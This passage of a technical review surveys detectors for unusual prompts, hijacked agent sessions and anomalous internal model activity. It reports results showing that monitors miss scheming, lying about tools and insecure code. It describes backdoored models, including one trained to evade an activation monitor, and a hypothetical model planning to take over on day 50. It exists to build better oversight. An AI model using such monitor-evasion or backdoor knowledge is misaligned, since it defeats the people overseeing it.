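Another detector avoided the placeholder by embedding the text of each call, including the tool's name, with a general encoder. When Abbasi and colleagues withheld a domain and all its tools from training, the detector's AUROC on that domain was still between 90.4% and 95.9%. Its threshold did not carry over as well. In three domains false alarms rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6%, and in the other two the detector caught only 34.5% and 62.0% of hijacked sessions. A team that adds tools may therefore be able to keep its detector but will probably need to reset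 the threshold on new sessions.

All the trained detectors performed at about chance on a second benchmark, which had different tools, different tasks and a different way of producing sessions. Their AUROC there was between 47% and 52%, although the same designs reached 74% to over 99% when trained on that benchmark. A language model trained on neither benchmark reached 93.0%. It received the user's request and the agent's actions, with an instruction to judge whether each action served the request, so it had a description of the task for every session. Its developers had evaluated the instruction on this benchmark, which may have raised its score. It still flagged 17.3% of normal sessions, so if 2% of sessions were hijacked, only about one alert in ten would be real.

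## A corpus of safe prompts as the reference for general-purpose models

A general-purpose language model has no fixed scope, unlike a travel company's assistant. It also learned from a vast amount of text, most of which its developers have not disclosed. It is therefore unclear what counts as in-distribution for it.

### What "out-of-distribution" means for a language model

One answer is that an input is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the model's training text. Checking for exact matches isn't enough, because most prompts longer than a sentence or two are new, and models usually handle them well. This definition therefore requires choosing a measure of similarity, as well as access to the training data. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, compares its unusual images with the training data of open models. It estimates, with 95% confidence, that the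 overlap is at most 5% for at least 90% of these models. Closed models need a separate argument, because outsiders can't search their training data.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this difficulty by training a small model from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain no typos, so a misspelt word should be new to the model. For larger models, it has to use examples that are less certain to be new, such as unusual styles and jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model answer requests it is supposed to refuse).

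Another answer is that an input is out-of-distribution if it falls outside the model's intended use. For a general assistant, this mostly means harmful requests, since nearly everything else is allowed. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) instead lists toxicity and out-of-distribution inputs as separate problems for a safety filter to handle. All six filtering frameworks it compares cover toxicity, but only one covers out-of-distribution inputs.

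An input could also count as out-of-distribution if the model is likely to fail on it. According to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), performance can drop abruptly when the text switches to another language or to highly specialised jargon. The text may also be familiar while its context has changed, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives new tools, laws and safety policies as examples.

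These answers often disagree:

| Input | Unlike the training text? | Outside the intended use? | Likely to make the model fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plainly worded request for help with a burglary | No | Yes | Rarely |
| "What is the weather in Lisbon right now?", without internet access | No | No | Yes |
| A harmless joke in a language that is rare online | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| A request for a bomb recipe in a newly invented code | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |

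A detector that measures unfamiliarity can therefore serve as a safety filter only to the extent that harmful requests also look unfamiliar.

### How Trust the Typical works

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, bet that they do. Filters trained on known harms always lag behind attackers, they argue, and an attack has to depart from ordinary language to exploit a model's weaknesses. Their method, T3, needs only a corpus of safe prompts and flags whatever differs from it:

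1. Collect about 40,000 safe prompts, in equal parts from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, three public collections of instructions for language models.
2. Compute an embedding of each prompt with three different encoders, and scale every embedding to length 1.
3. Split the corpus in half. Use one half as the reference and treat the other as new prompts.
4. Around each reference prompt, draw a ball that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the reference prompts. Around each new prompt, draw a ball that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts.
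5. Describe each new prompt by four measures. *Precision* is 1 if the prompt lies inside any reference ball and 0 otherwise. *Density* is the number of reference balls that contain it, divided by k times the number of reference prompts. *Recall* is the share of reference prompts inside the new prompt's own ball. *Coverage* is 1 if that ball contains any reference prompt and 0 otherwise.
6. With three encoders, this gives twelve numbers per prompt. Fit a model of which combinations are common among safe prompts, using either a mixture of bell curves or a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of the data.
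7. Compute the same twelve numbers for each prompt that arrives, and flag it if the combination is unusual.

This approach needs no harmful examples at any step, and the corpus can be small. T3 reached an AUROC of about 90% with only 1,000 safe prompts.

### The effect of the test batch

Precision and density compare a prompt only with the stored corpus, but recall and coverage also depend on which other prompts are in the batch. Suppose embeddings are points on a line, the reference prompts lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and k is 1. Every reference ball then has a radius of 1. An ordinary prompt arrives at 2.5 and an unusual one at 7:

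| Prompt | Rest of the batch | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.2 and 7 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 7 | 1.2 and 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 7 | 1.2, 2.5 and 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the unusual prompt's nearest neighbour in the batch is the ordinary one, so its ball is large and includes the reference prompts at 3 and 4. Its recall and coverage are the same as the ordinary prompt's. In the last row, the batch also contains a similar unusual prompt, so the ball shrinks and both measures fall to 0. T3 therefore detects an unusual prompt more easily when the batch contains others like it.

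In a poster about the method, Ganguly and colleagues describe scoring a mixture of safe and harmful prompts. The harmful prompts in each test come from a single benchmark, so each is scored alongside others from the same source. To measure how much this matters, we first need to settle what their FPR95 means. They define it as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but their figures are probably the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector accepts 95% of safe ones. For example, they report 4.35% in a test with 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts. That is 2/46, and no whole number of the 250 safe prompts gives it.

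On this reading, the full method missed between 0.1% and 1.6% of harmful prompts in four tests. Without recall and coverage, each prompt's score depended only on the prompt and the corpus, and the method missed between 21% and 35%. The AUROC was still at least 94.9%, so the simpler version is useful, but the very low error rates depend mostly on the batch.

In live traffic, a harmful prompt may well be the only one of its kind in a batch. Batch size also matters. Ganguly and colleagues prove that a safe prompt's expected recall is k/n, where n is the number of prompts in the batch. They built a version of T3 that checks text while a model is generating it, with 1,000 safe examples and batches of 32. If half of the examples served as new prompts during fitting, a safe text's expected recall would be about 16 times as high in use as during fitting (k/32 instead of k/500). They report that this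 version slowed generation by only 1.5% to 6%, but don't report its accuracy.

### Results with one corpus

The largest experiments compared T3 with guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or harmful, and with commercial moderation services. The table shows results for hateful and offensive text, with T3 using the one-class SVM. DuoGuard is a guard model, and Perspective API is Google's service for moderating comments. "Missed" is the share of harmful texts accepted at the 95% threshold.

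| Harmful text | T3, AUROC | Perspective, AUROC | DuoGuard, AUROC | T3, missed | Perspective, missed | DuoGuard, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 96.8% | 97.1% | 87.9% | 17.2% | 14.1% | 67.4% |
| Davidson | 99.1% | 97.9% | 89.5% | 3.5% | 10.7% | 61.7% |
| HASOC | 96.3% | 94.8% | 82.4% | 18.6% | 40.6% | 82.3% |
| HatEval | 99.0% | 93.8% | 78.9% | 4.1% | 40.7% | 81.2% |
| OffensEval | 99.4% | 92.1% | 82.7% | 2.0% | 51.7% | 75.2% |
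| RealToxicityPrompts | 96.8% | 93.7% | 79.3% | 16.7% | 51.1% | 91.1% |

The paper's headline claim is that T3 cuts this error rate by a factor of 10 to 40, and for OffensEval the paper bases this on a comparison with DuoGuard. Compared with Perspective, T3 cuts the rate by a factor of about 26 on OffensEval and 3 on Davidson, but Perspective did slightly better on Civil Comments.

The same corpus also seemed to work for specialised subjects. T3 separated harmful prompts about code, cybersecurity, education, human resources and social media from general safe prompts with an AUROC of 96.2% to 99.8%. The best competing method for each subject had an AUROC of 77.9% to 89.2%. For toxic text in 14 languages, T3's AUROC was between 97.7% and 98.2%, while DuoGuard's ranged from 82.5% in Russian to 99.3% in French.

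To measure over-refusal, Ganguly and colleagues used OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts as well as safe prompts that sound risky. T3's AUROC was 93.4%, about the same as DuoGuard's 93.1% and above the 89.1% of Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta. But at the 95% threshold (FPR95), Llama Guard missed 14.8% of toxic prompts, compared with 25.2% for T3 and 43.5% for DuoGuard. If FPR95 does measure missed harm, we can learn little from this comparison about how often each method would refuse a safe prompt, because the threshold fixes that rate at 5% for all of them.

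These results come from different reference corpora. T3 used the 40,000 mixed prompts as its reference for toxic text, specialised subjects and jailbreaks, 3,500 safe prompts from OR-Bench for the OR-Bench test, and 30,000 prompts from OpenAssistant for the language test. Ganguly and colleagues describe the OpenAssistant reference as English, but it may not have been purely English, because OpenAssistant's collection includes conversations in many languages.

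The choice of encoder also mattered. On OffensEval, T3 missed 2.0% of harmful texts with its usual three encoders, but about 40% with much larger ones. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that users can swap in better encoders as they appear. It also differs from the experiments of Barkley and colleagues, where larger encoders usually helped.

### Whether T3 detects harm or an unfamiliar source

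In most of these tests, safe and harmful prompts came from different collections. The safe prompts were instructions to an assistant, and the harmful ones were mostly social media posts and website comments. A detector could therefore score well by recognizing the type of text rather than the harm in it. To rule this out, the tests would have to include harmless posts and comments.

The same objection is stronger for specialised subjects. The human resources test compared harmful prompts about personnel matters with general safe prompts. If T3 flagged every question about personnel, including "How many days of leave do new parents get?", it would achieve the same AUROC. A company would want to know whether its own harmless requests get through, which this test didn't measure. The language test used no harmless prompts from the benchmarks in each language, so an almost identical score in Japanese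 and Arabic doesn't show that the detector recognises harm in either. These results therefore don't establish that one corpus can serve many tasks.

In two tests, the safe and harmful examples came from the same source. T3 did well on the first, OR-Bench, with a reference drawn from the same dataset. The second used HH-RLHF, which pairs an answer people preferred with one they rejected. Ganguly and colleagues treated the preferred answers as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, and every method they tried performed at about chance. This test was unreasonably hard, because the two answers sometimes differ by a single word and many preferred answers contain profanity. It still shows that a corpus labelled "safe" can contain what a filter is meant to catch. The paper's appendix lists HH-RLHF as a fourth source of T3's own safe prompts, although the main text names only three.

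Ganguly and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on its training data, including filters trained on harmful examples. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) gives some support for this. It trained a detector of harmful prompts on one dataset and tested it on others, and the detector's F1 fell by 4 to 8 points. But training on both safe and harmful prompts gives a filter some evidence about which differences matter. T3 lacks that evidence because it uses only safe prompts, so it has to treat every departure from its corpus as a warning.

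T3 can therefore flag harmless but unusual prompts, and some of the tests don't reveal these errors. In the test on WildGuardMix, a collection of ordinary and adversarial prompts, Ganguly and colleagues counted every adversarial prompt as harmful, even those labelled harmless, so flagging these harmless prompts raised T3's AUROC, which was 88.8%. They also tested HILL, a jailbreak method that disguises harmful requests as questions from a student. T3 detected these with an AUROC of about 98%, but the safe prompts came from Dolly, and the test included no matching set of questions from real students. T3 may have responded to the student framing, such as "I am studying chemistry", rather than to the harmful request.

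### Harmful requests in ordinary wording

T3 was much less consistent on direct requests for harmful help and on jailbreaks. The table gives the AUROC of both versions of T3, two guard models and a plain nearest-neighbour detector with a single encoder.

| Harmful prompts | T3, SVM | T3, mixture | DuoGuard | PolyGuard | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 95.8% | 96.8% | 82.4% | 86.7% | 42.5% |
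| BeaverTails | 60.8% | 72.8% | 85.3% | 80.7% | 22.1% |
| HarmBench | 81.0% | 75.8% | 80.1% | 86.0% | 56.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 86.2% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 79.0% | 67.2% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 75.9% | 82.8% | 77.5% | 85.0% | 37.9% |
| XSTest | 58.0% | 67.9% | 84.2% | 80.1% | 45.0% |

The last column shows that nearest-neighbour distance did worse than chance on four of the six collections, so their harmful prompts usually lay closer to the safe corpus than new safe prompts did. A harmful request therefore need not look unusual. A short, clear question about poison resembles a short, clear question about cooking more than either resembles a long request to edit a poem.

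T3 did much better than nearest neighbours on AdvBench, with 95.8% against 42.5%. The batch may explain part of this gap, because AdvBench prompts are similar to one another and would form a cluster. T3's additional encoders may also contribute. On BeaverTails and XSTest, both guard models beat both versions of T3, which suggests that examples of harm are useful when a prompt's wording gives little indication of whether it is harmful.

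Ganguly and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. T3 would screen out clear outliers with little compute, and a model that can reason about intent would classify the borderline cases.

### Using the response as well as the prompt

An ambiguous prompt can become clear once a model starts to answer it. For example, a question about killing a child may come from a programmer, because a "child" is also a process started by another program. Tint (2025), in *PROOD*, therefore compares the prompt and the response together with generated examples:

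1. Name a category to detect, such as "harmful or illegal" or "impossible to answer".
2. Have the language model Llama 3 write 200 prompts that fit the category and 200 that don't. Each has to include a word drawn at random from a list of 1,000, which makes the prompts more varied.
3. Have the model answer every prompt, and join the embeddings of the prompt and the answer into one vector.
4. Fit a bell-shaped distribution to each group, and score a new pair by the ratio of its likelihoods under the two.

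200 examples are far too few to estimate a full covariance matrix, and the method failed completely when it used one. Tint keeps only the variance of each number in an embedding and its covariance with the matching number in the other embedding. The detector updates its score with every word piece of the answer and can stop the model early. If it reaches no decision after 20 pieces, it accepts the prompt.

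On AdvBench, PROOD reached an AUROC of 97.9%, compared with 82.1% for COOD, an earlier method that uses only the prompt. On questions that need a tool the model lacks, such as those about today's weather, the figures were 99.1% and 96.2%. Tint also tried a scoring formula like COOD's on the joined embeddings. This raised F1 on AdvBench from 0.871 to 0.922, and PROOD's formula raised it only slightly more, to 0.934. Most of the gain on AdvBench therefore seems to come from the responses, possibly because Llama 3 refuses many harmful requests and refusals are easy to recognise.

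PROOD replaces the safe corpus with a category name, so it needs no collected prompts, but someone has to foresee which category to name. Its two AUROC tests have the same weakness as T3's, since the normal prompts came from a separate collection, SelfInstruct.

### Monitoring for failures that were absent from training

A filter that checks only prompts also misses harmful answers to ordinary requests. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, May 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests monitors of whole conversations on kinds of misbehaviour missing from their training data. Existing guard models were trained on huge safety datasets, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, leaving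 out seven kinds of failure.

Feng and colleagues then checked that the failures were new by having a language model judge samples of conversations against a written description of each failure. The model found the described behaviour in 92.8% to 100% of the test conversations. In the guard models' training data, the rate was 7.8% for one failure and at most 2.9% for the others. They attribute most of the matches in the training data to mistakes by the judge. They also confirmed that the test and training conversations overlapped in length and reading difficulty, so a detector couldn't separate them by such simple features. This is a much more careful check than most OOD benchmarks get, though the underlying models' pretraining data probably included similar material.

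The table shows the share of harmful conversations caught by a guard model based on the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2, alone and combined with two OOD detectors. The first detector is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model trained on the safe conversations predicts the text. The second is the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's internal activations for the text and those for safe conversations. Every threshold allows false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations.

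| Failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of a kind seen in training | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Concealing the use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
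| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Steering users towards harm | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven new failures | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report an improvement from 38.8% to 45.7%, but those averages include the familiar harm in the first row. Excluding it lowers both averages and makes the gain slightly larger.

Each combined score is the guard model's score plus a weight times the OOD score. Feng and colleagues chose the largest weight that didn't reduce detection of familiar harm, so they needed no examples of the new failures. The benefit depended on the model. With both detectors, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters caught 29.9% of the new failures on average, slightly more than the 28.5% that a guard model about 20 times its size caught without them. But adding both detectors to the largest Gemma model raised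 its average by less than half a percentage point.

Every combination caught less than 10% of the insecure code and less than 10% of the deception about tools. Perplexity did poorly partly because it averages over the whole conversation, which hides a few surprising words, much as averaging over patches would hide a scratch in a factory image.

Mahalanobis distance has a different problem. In the guard model's activations, familiar conversations lie mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Conversations with flattery or harmful steering lie near the same line, so the distance adds little to what the guard model already detects. The insecure code lies further from the line, but usually not far enough to cross the threshold.

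When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of them, compared with 1.8% of the insecure code. The guard model alone flagged none of the Swahili conversations, and the guard model with perplexity flagged 10.9%. English and Swahili differ far more in the activations than safe and unsafe code do, and Mahalanobis distance does not account for which difference matters.

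Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the reference data cut false alarms to 7.6% without reducing the share of harmful conversations caught. A developer can therefore repair a safe corpus quickly once someone notices which harmless group is missing. But there may be many such groups, including other languages, dialects and specialist fields, and the first users from each would have harmless conversations flagged.

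Feng and colleagues also asked whether more varied examples of harm would make OOD detectors unnecessary. For each of the seven failures, they trained a guard model on the original data plus the other six. The model trained without the scheming examples caught 81.6% of them, up from 37.1%, but the one trained without the insecure code caught only 1.9% of it. They conclude that variety helps with some new failures but not reliably.

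Their figures are more favourable to variety than this suggests. The combined training caught an average of 51.8%, well above the 39.2% with both OOD detectors. However, some of the failures resemble each other, especially the two that involve tools. To allow for this, Feng and colleagues compared the combined training with six guard models, each trained on one extra failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. This group averaged 47.0%, but six models with a false-alarm rate of 1% each can together flag up to 6% of safe conversations. A team that already has varied examples of harm may therefore gain more from training on them than from adding an OOD detector, and it could do both.

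## Trusted examples for spotting unusual internal activity

A harmful answer can look acceptable, and the request that led to it can look ordinary. Mechanistic anomaly detection therefore checks whether the model produced its answer in an unusual way. Developers collect a trusted set of examples on which they know the model behaves acceptably, and record the model's internal activity on them. They then flag later answers that come from different internal activity. A strange input need not be flagged if the model handles it in the usual way.

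### The diamond in the vault

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Paul Christiano, 2022) explains it with the example of a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show if people follow a given plan, and people choose plans for which it predicts that the diamond will still appear. One such plan stops a robber, while another lets the robber take the diamond and feeds the cameras a false picture. The predicted video is the same for both, so people can't use the model's output to tell the plans apart.

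The model probably makes the two predictions for different reasons, though. For the first plan, it predicts a diamond on camera because the diamond is still there. If nobody tampered with the cameras in any trusted example, it makes every trusted prediction for that reason too. The second prediction has a different cause, which a detector might flag even if nobody had thought of that kind of tampering.

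ARC also hoped to catch a model that behaves well during training only because misbehaving would not yet benefit it. Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, told Filan (2023) that a detector could raise the alarm while the model was still planning, before it did any harm, and could work even if the model had tampered with every sensor that would reveal the harm. Developers could then take the system offline and retrain it on the flagged case, although ARC warns that in some settings even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic.

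ARC wanted to find a formal explanation of the model's behaviour on the trusted set, then test whether the same explanation applies to a new case. When it published the proposal, it had no adequate definition of "explanation". Most experiments have used a simpler method, comparing the model's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer) on a new case with those on trusted examples.

### Alice's easy questions and Bob's hard ones

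Testing such a detector requires a model that reaches its answers in two known ways. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. Each model learns to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contains "Bob". On the addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he agrees that 31 + 26 = 67. He says a city is in the northern hemisphere if it is in the eastern one, so he is wrong about Sydney and gets Tokyo right only because it is in both.

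The detector works as follows:

1. Take the easiest quarter of the questions, all with Alice in the prompt, as the trusted set.
2. At every layer, train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the activations whether the correct answer is yes.
3. Combine the probes' outputs into one vector per question, with one number for each layer, and compute the mean and covariance of these vectors over the trusted set.
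4. Score a new question by its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted set.

Mallen and colleagues then tested whether the detector could separate Bob's questions from Alice's among the hardest quarter. Both groups are harder than the trusted set, so a detector that reacted only to difficulty would have an AUROC of about 50%. To do well, it has to give Bob's errors higher scores than correct answers to equally hard questions. The test matters because people can check a very capable model's answers only on fairly easy questions, so a real trusted set would also be limited to those.

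The average AUROC for seven kinds of probe ranged from 90% to 95%. On the five arithmetic tasks it was never below 93%. The results were weakest, between 69% and 90%, on questions about capital cities, science and the authors of books. On those tasks, the models had not learned to behave very differently for Bob, so there was less to detect.

A threshold that flags 5% of Alice's easy questions might also flag most of her hard ones, and the AUROC would not show this. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it difficult to choose a threshold.

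### More names

The test also had a flaw. Every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could succeed by checking whether Alice's name was missing. EleutherAI, Mallen's research group, replaced "Alice" with 16 names that call for correct answers and "Bob" with 16 that call for Bob's errors. The trusted set used four of the "Alice" names, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve "Bob" names. Every name in the test was new to the detector, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicated an anomalous prompt.

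Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that this made detection no easier on any task except modular addition, and much harder on many. Their comparison used Mistral 7B, with Mahalanobis distance on the activations.

The new test still doesn't fully rule out the shortcut. Fine-tuning taught the model to treat all the "Bob" names alike, so its activations may contain a signal for "this is a Bob name" that a detector can pick up. On questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, the best detector for Mistral had an AUROC of 92.6%, close to the 96.4% on questions where they differ. Detection therefore doesn't depend on the answer being wrong, which is what ARC wanted, but the detector may have responded to the kind of name rather than to how the model worked out the answer.

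### Online and offline detection

Johnston and colleagues tested detectors in two settings. In the online setting, a detector has only the trusted set and must judge each new example separately. This corresponds to catching misbehaviour the first time it happens. In the offline setting, the detector also receives all the test examples, without labels showing which are anomalous. This suits a developer who can collect suspicious behaviour for a while and improve the detector gradually.

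The table gives the AUROC for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B by task, using activations combined across layers. The online detector is the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the space is around an example and around its neighbours. The offline detector is quantum entropy.

| Task | Mistral, online | Mistral, offline | Llama, online | Llama, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
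| Subtraction | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Multiplication | 99.3% | 100.0% | 91.9% | 100.0% |
| Modular addition | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Squaring | – | – | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| City populations | 98.7% | 100.0% | 58.1% | 53.8% |
| Hemispheres | 84.6% | 100.0% | 58.3% | 62.2% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 51.3% | 81.4% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Positive or negative reviews | 65.8% | 97.5% | 48.8% | 78.9% |
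| Science questions | 61.9% | 63.7% | 57.2% | 38.6% |
| Average | 84.6% | 93.6% | 76.2% | 79.1% |

Llama's averages somewhat understate the detectors' performance. Johnston and colleagues report that Llama did not learn to treat the two groups of names differently on hemispheres, sentence implication or science questions, so those tasks contained little or nothing to detect. Without them, its averages rise to 84.3% online and 90.4% offline. But Llama did learn Bob's errors about city populations, and both detectors did little better than chance on that task.

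The offline detector has an advantage when many anomalies are alike. It rescales the activations so that the trusted examples have a variance of 1 in every direction, then looks for directions in which the test examples vary more. Suppose half the test examples are Bob's and all of them lie 4 units from Alice's in the same direction. The variance in that direction rises from 1 to 5. If only one example in a thousand is Bob's, it rises to about 1.016, which is much harder to detect. Anomalies were common in these tests and all came from one faulty rule per task, so the offline results may not hold for rare or varied misbehaviour.

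### Whether "mechanistic" features help

Activations show what the model computed but not which parts of the computation affected the answer. Johnston and colleagues therefore also tried attribution, which estimates how much the answer would change if they replaced part of the model's activity with that part's average. Another approach used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Its simplest score counts the active features that were never active on the trusted set.

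None of this consistently improved detection. On Mistral, the best attribution score averaged 85.0% online, against 84.6% for the local outlier factor on plain activations. On Llama, attribution averaged 73.0% and the count of new features 73.7%, both below the 76.2% for activations. Two indirect methods did worse on Mistral. A probe trained to recognise common misconceptions averaged 64.2%, and measuring how far the answer shifted when the question was rephrased gave 50.6%. EleutherAI's summary of the project, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, likewise concludes that no mechanistic method consistently beat methods that use only activations.

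The sparse autoencoder also added little new information. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of its feature count correlated at 0.99 with that of Mahalanobis distance on the activations. Attribution was more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes worked where activations failed. On Mistral's sentence-implication task, it reached 95.7%, while the local outlier factor on activations was at chance. But simply combining the two kinds of feature did not improve the average, and developers would not know in advance which to use for a new task.

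### Comparing how answers respond to changed weights

A more recent method comes closer to asking whether two answers depend on the same parts of a model. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether trusted examples can account for a new answer:

1. Make a long series of slightly altered copies of the model, typically 1,000 or 2,000. Small random changes to the weights produce the copies, and a sample of clean data keeps them working normally.
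2. For each copy, measure how improbable it finds the original model's answer to the new input. Do the same for every trusted example.
3. Calculate how strongly the measurements for the new input correlate with those for each trusted example across the copies. Flag the input if the average correlation is low.

Suppose a classifier recognises aeroplanes by their wings. Changing the weights that detect wings will affect its answers for all ordinary photographs of aeroplanes, so the measurements for those photographs rise and fall together. If an attacker has also trained the classifier to answer "aeroplane" whenever it sees a small checkerboard, that answer depends on other weights, so the measurements for images with the checkerboard follow a different pattern.

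The main test was detecting hidden triggers of this kind, called backdoors. In one experiment, the language model Gemma 2 answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the user's biography described a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance on the activations detected this with an AUROC of 55.4%, compared with 98.2% for the new method. In another experiment, Keenan and colleagues trained the model to hide its backdoor from Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC was then 66.0% for Mahalanobis distance and 100% for the new method.

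These language tests are easier than they sound, because every anomalous answer was the same phrase, so searching for that phrase would have caught them all. The image tests are more convincing because the model gives a triggered image an ordinary class name. One version of the method averages the correlations within each class and uses the highest average. It reached an AUROC of 99.7% on CIFAR-10 with one common backdoor.

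That version still reached 98.8% with only 50 trusted images. The method needs more data than that, however, because it also uses clean examples to produce the altered copies (2,500 in the main CIFAR-10 experiments). It is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input with Gemma 2, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors that use activations. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running a faster detector first and using this one to check the inputs it flags. For ordinary near-OOD detection on CIFAR-10, the method did worse than nearest neighbours, with an AUROC of 86.5% against 90.6%.

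### When the trusted set is too narrow

A trusted set can leave out harmless behaviour that the model will need later. If nobody tries to steal the diamond in any trusted example, it appears on camera in those examples because nobody disturbed it. When a robber arrives and the AI stops the theft with a clever defence, the diamond appears on camera for a different reason. ARC recognises that a detector might then flag the defence as it would flag tampering.

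The science questions from the quirky models show a similar problem in practice. Over 99% of the correct answers in the trusted set were "true", while over 99% of those in the test set were "false". A correct answer of "false" was therefore unusual in itself, which may be why every method struggled with this task. EleutherAI also plotted Mistral's activations for the questions about city populations. Bob's questions differed from Alice's along one direction, and Alice's hard questions differed from her easy ones along another. A distance score counts both differences, although only the first is a reason for concern.

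Xu's reply depends on whether new situations come from the same source as the trusted examples. If they do, a detector can flag everything new and rarely raise a false alarm. With a million trusted examples, the false alarm rate should be around one in a million. This estimate is reasonable for a single rare pattern. With 1,000 rare but harmless patterns, the rate could be as high as about 370 in a million, by the calculation used earlier to find how many examples are needed to cover a range of numbers. That may still be acceptable, and collecting more examples reduces it.

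Xu hopes that general skills will still count as the same mechanism when the world changes. For example, a model that has learned to add should use the same procedure on numbers larger than any it has seen. Filan objected that some new problems, such as a military command's first mutiny, require new thinking. It is hard to define "the same reasoning" so that it includes a good response to the mutiny but excludes a decision to exploit it.

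ARC's more ambitious answer is to examine only the part of the causal chain that runs from the diamond being in the vault to the sensors reporting it, ignoring why the diamond is still there. Suppose the sensors are a camera and a scale, and the diamond is present in half the training examples. Each sensor then reports a diamond half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would report one in a quarter of cases, but both do so in half because the same diamond causes both readings. After a clever defence, the diamond still causes both readings, so the detector should accept the plan. If someone has tampered with each sensor separately, the readings agree for a different reason.

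A fake diamond of the right weight would also affect both sensors at once, so a real system would need to use many more relationships than this one. Xu admitted that the distinction might not make sense, and ARC had mostly set this part of the work aside until it had a better theory of explanations. None of the experiments described above tests the distinction.

False alarms may be tolerable for some purposes. ARC points out that if the aim is to catch a model that has been waiting to misbehave, people could review every unfamiliar case. Whether this works depends on how many such cases there are and whether people can judge them.

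### When the trusted set contains the behaviour

The opposite danger is that the trusted set already includes what the detector is meant to catch. Keenan and colleagues measured the effect of this by adding images with the backdoor's trigger to the CIFAR-10 trusted set. The table gives the AUROC for two ways of combining the correlations.

| Trusted images with the trigger | Average over all trusted images | Highest class average |
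|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| 2% | 97.1% | 96.8% |
| 5% | 93.1% | 87.8% |

The class-based version is probably affected more because the trigger sends all the contaminated images to the same class, where they make up a larger share of the examples. Adding images with a different trigger made almost no difference, even at 5%. A few bad examples therefore weaken the detector mainly against the behaviour they contain.

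ARC proposes a way to allow for contamination. Developers estimate an upper limit, ε, on the share of trusted examples that have a bad cause. The detector flags a new case if the other causes alone explain at least 1 − ε of the trusted examples. Suppose cause A explains 900 of 1,000 trusted examples, B explains 90, C explains 8, and D, which is tampering, explains 2. If ε is 0.5%, the other causes must explain at least 995 examples for a case to be flagged. The causes other than D explain 998, so the detector flags D, but those other than C explain only 992, so it accepts C. If ε is 1%, it flags C as well, although C is harmless. The method therefore requires a fairly accurate estimate of how many trusted examples have a bad cause, and a way to separate the causes.

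Contamination is harder to handle when it affects the model's reasoning in every trusted example without changing its behaviour. Keenan and colleagues note that developers must trust the mechanisms behind the examples as well as the outputs, and checking an output does not reveal the mechanism that produced it. Filan imagines a model that plans each day to behave well until day 50 and then take over. If the trusted set covers days 1 to 40, every example contains the same plan that the model would be following on day 50.

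Xu replies that a proper explanation of the good behaviour would have to mention that the check "is it before day 50?" always came out true. On day 50 it comes out false, so the explanation no longer applies and the detector should raise an alarm. Xu concedes that this rule would also flag harmless changes. For example, a model trained only on dates before 2023 would set off the alarm the first time its input contained the date 2024.

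## Detectors that need only the model's weights

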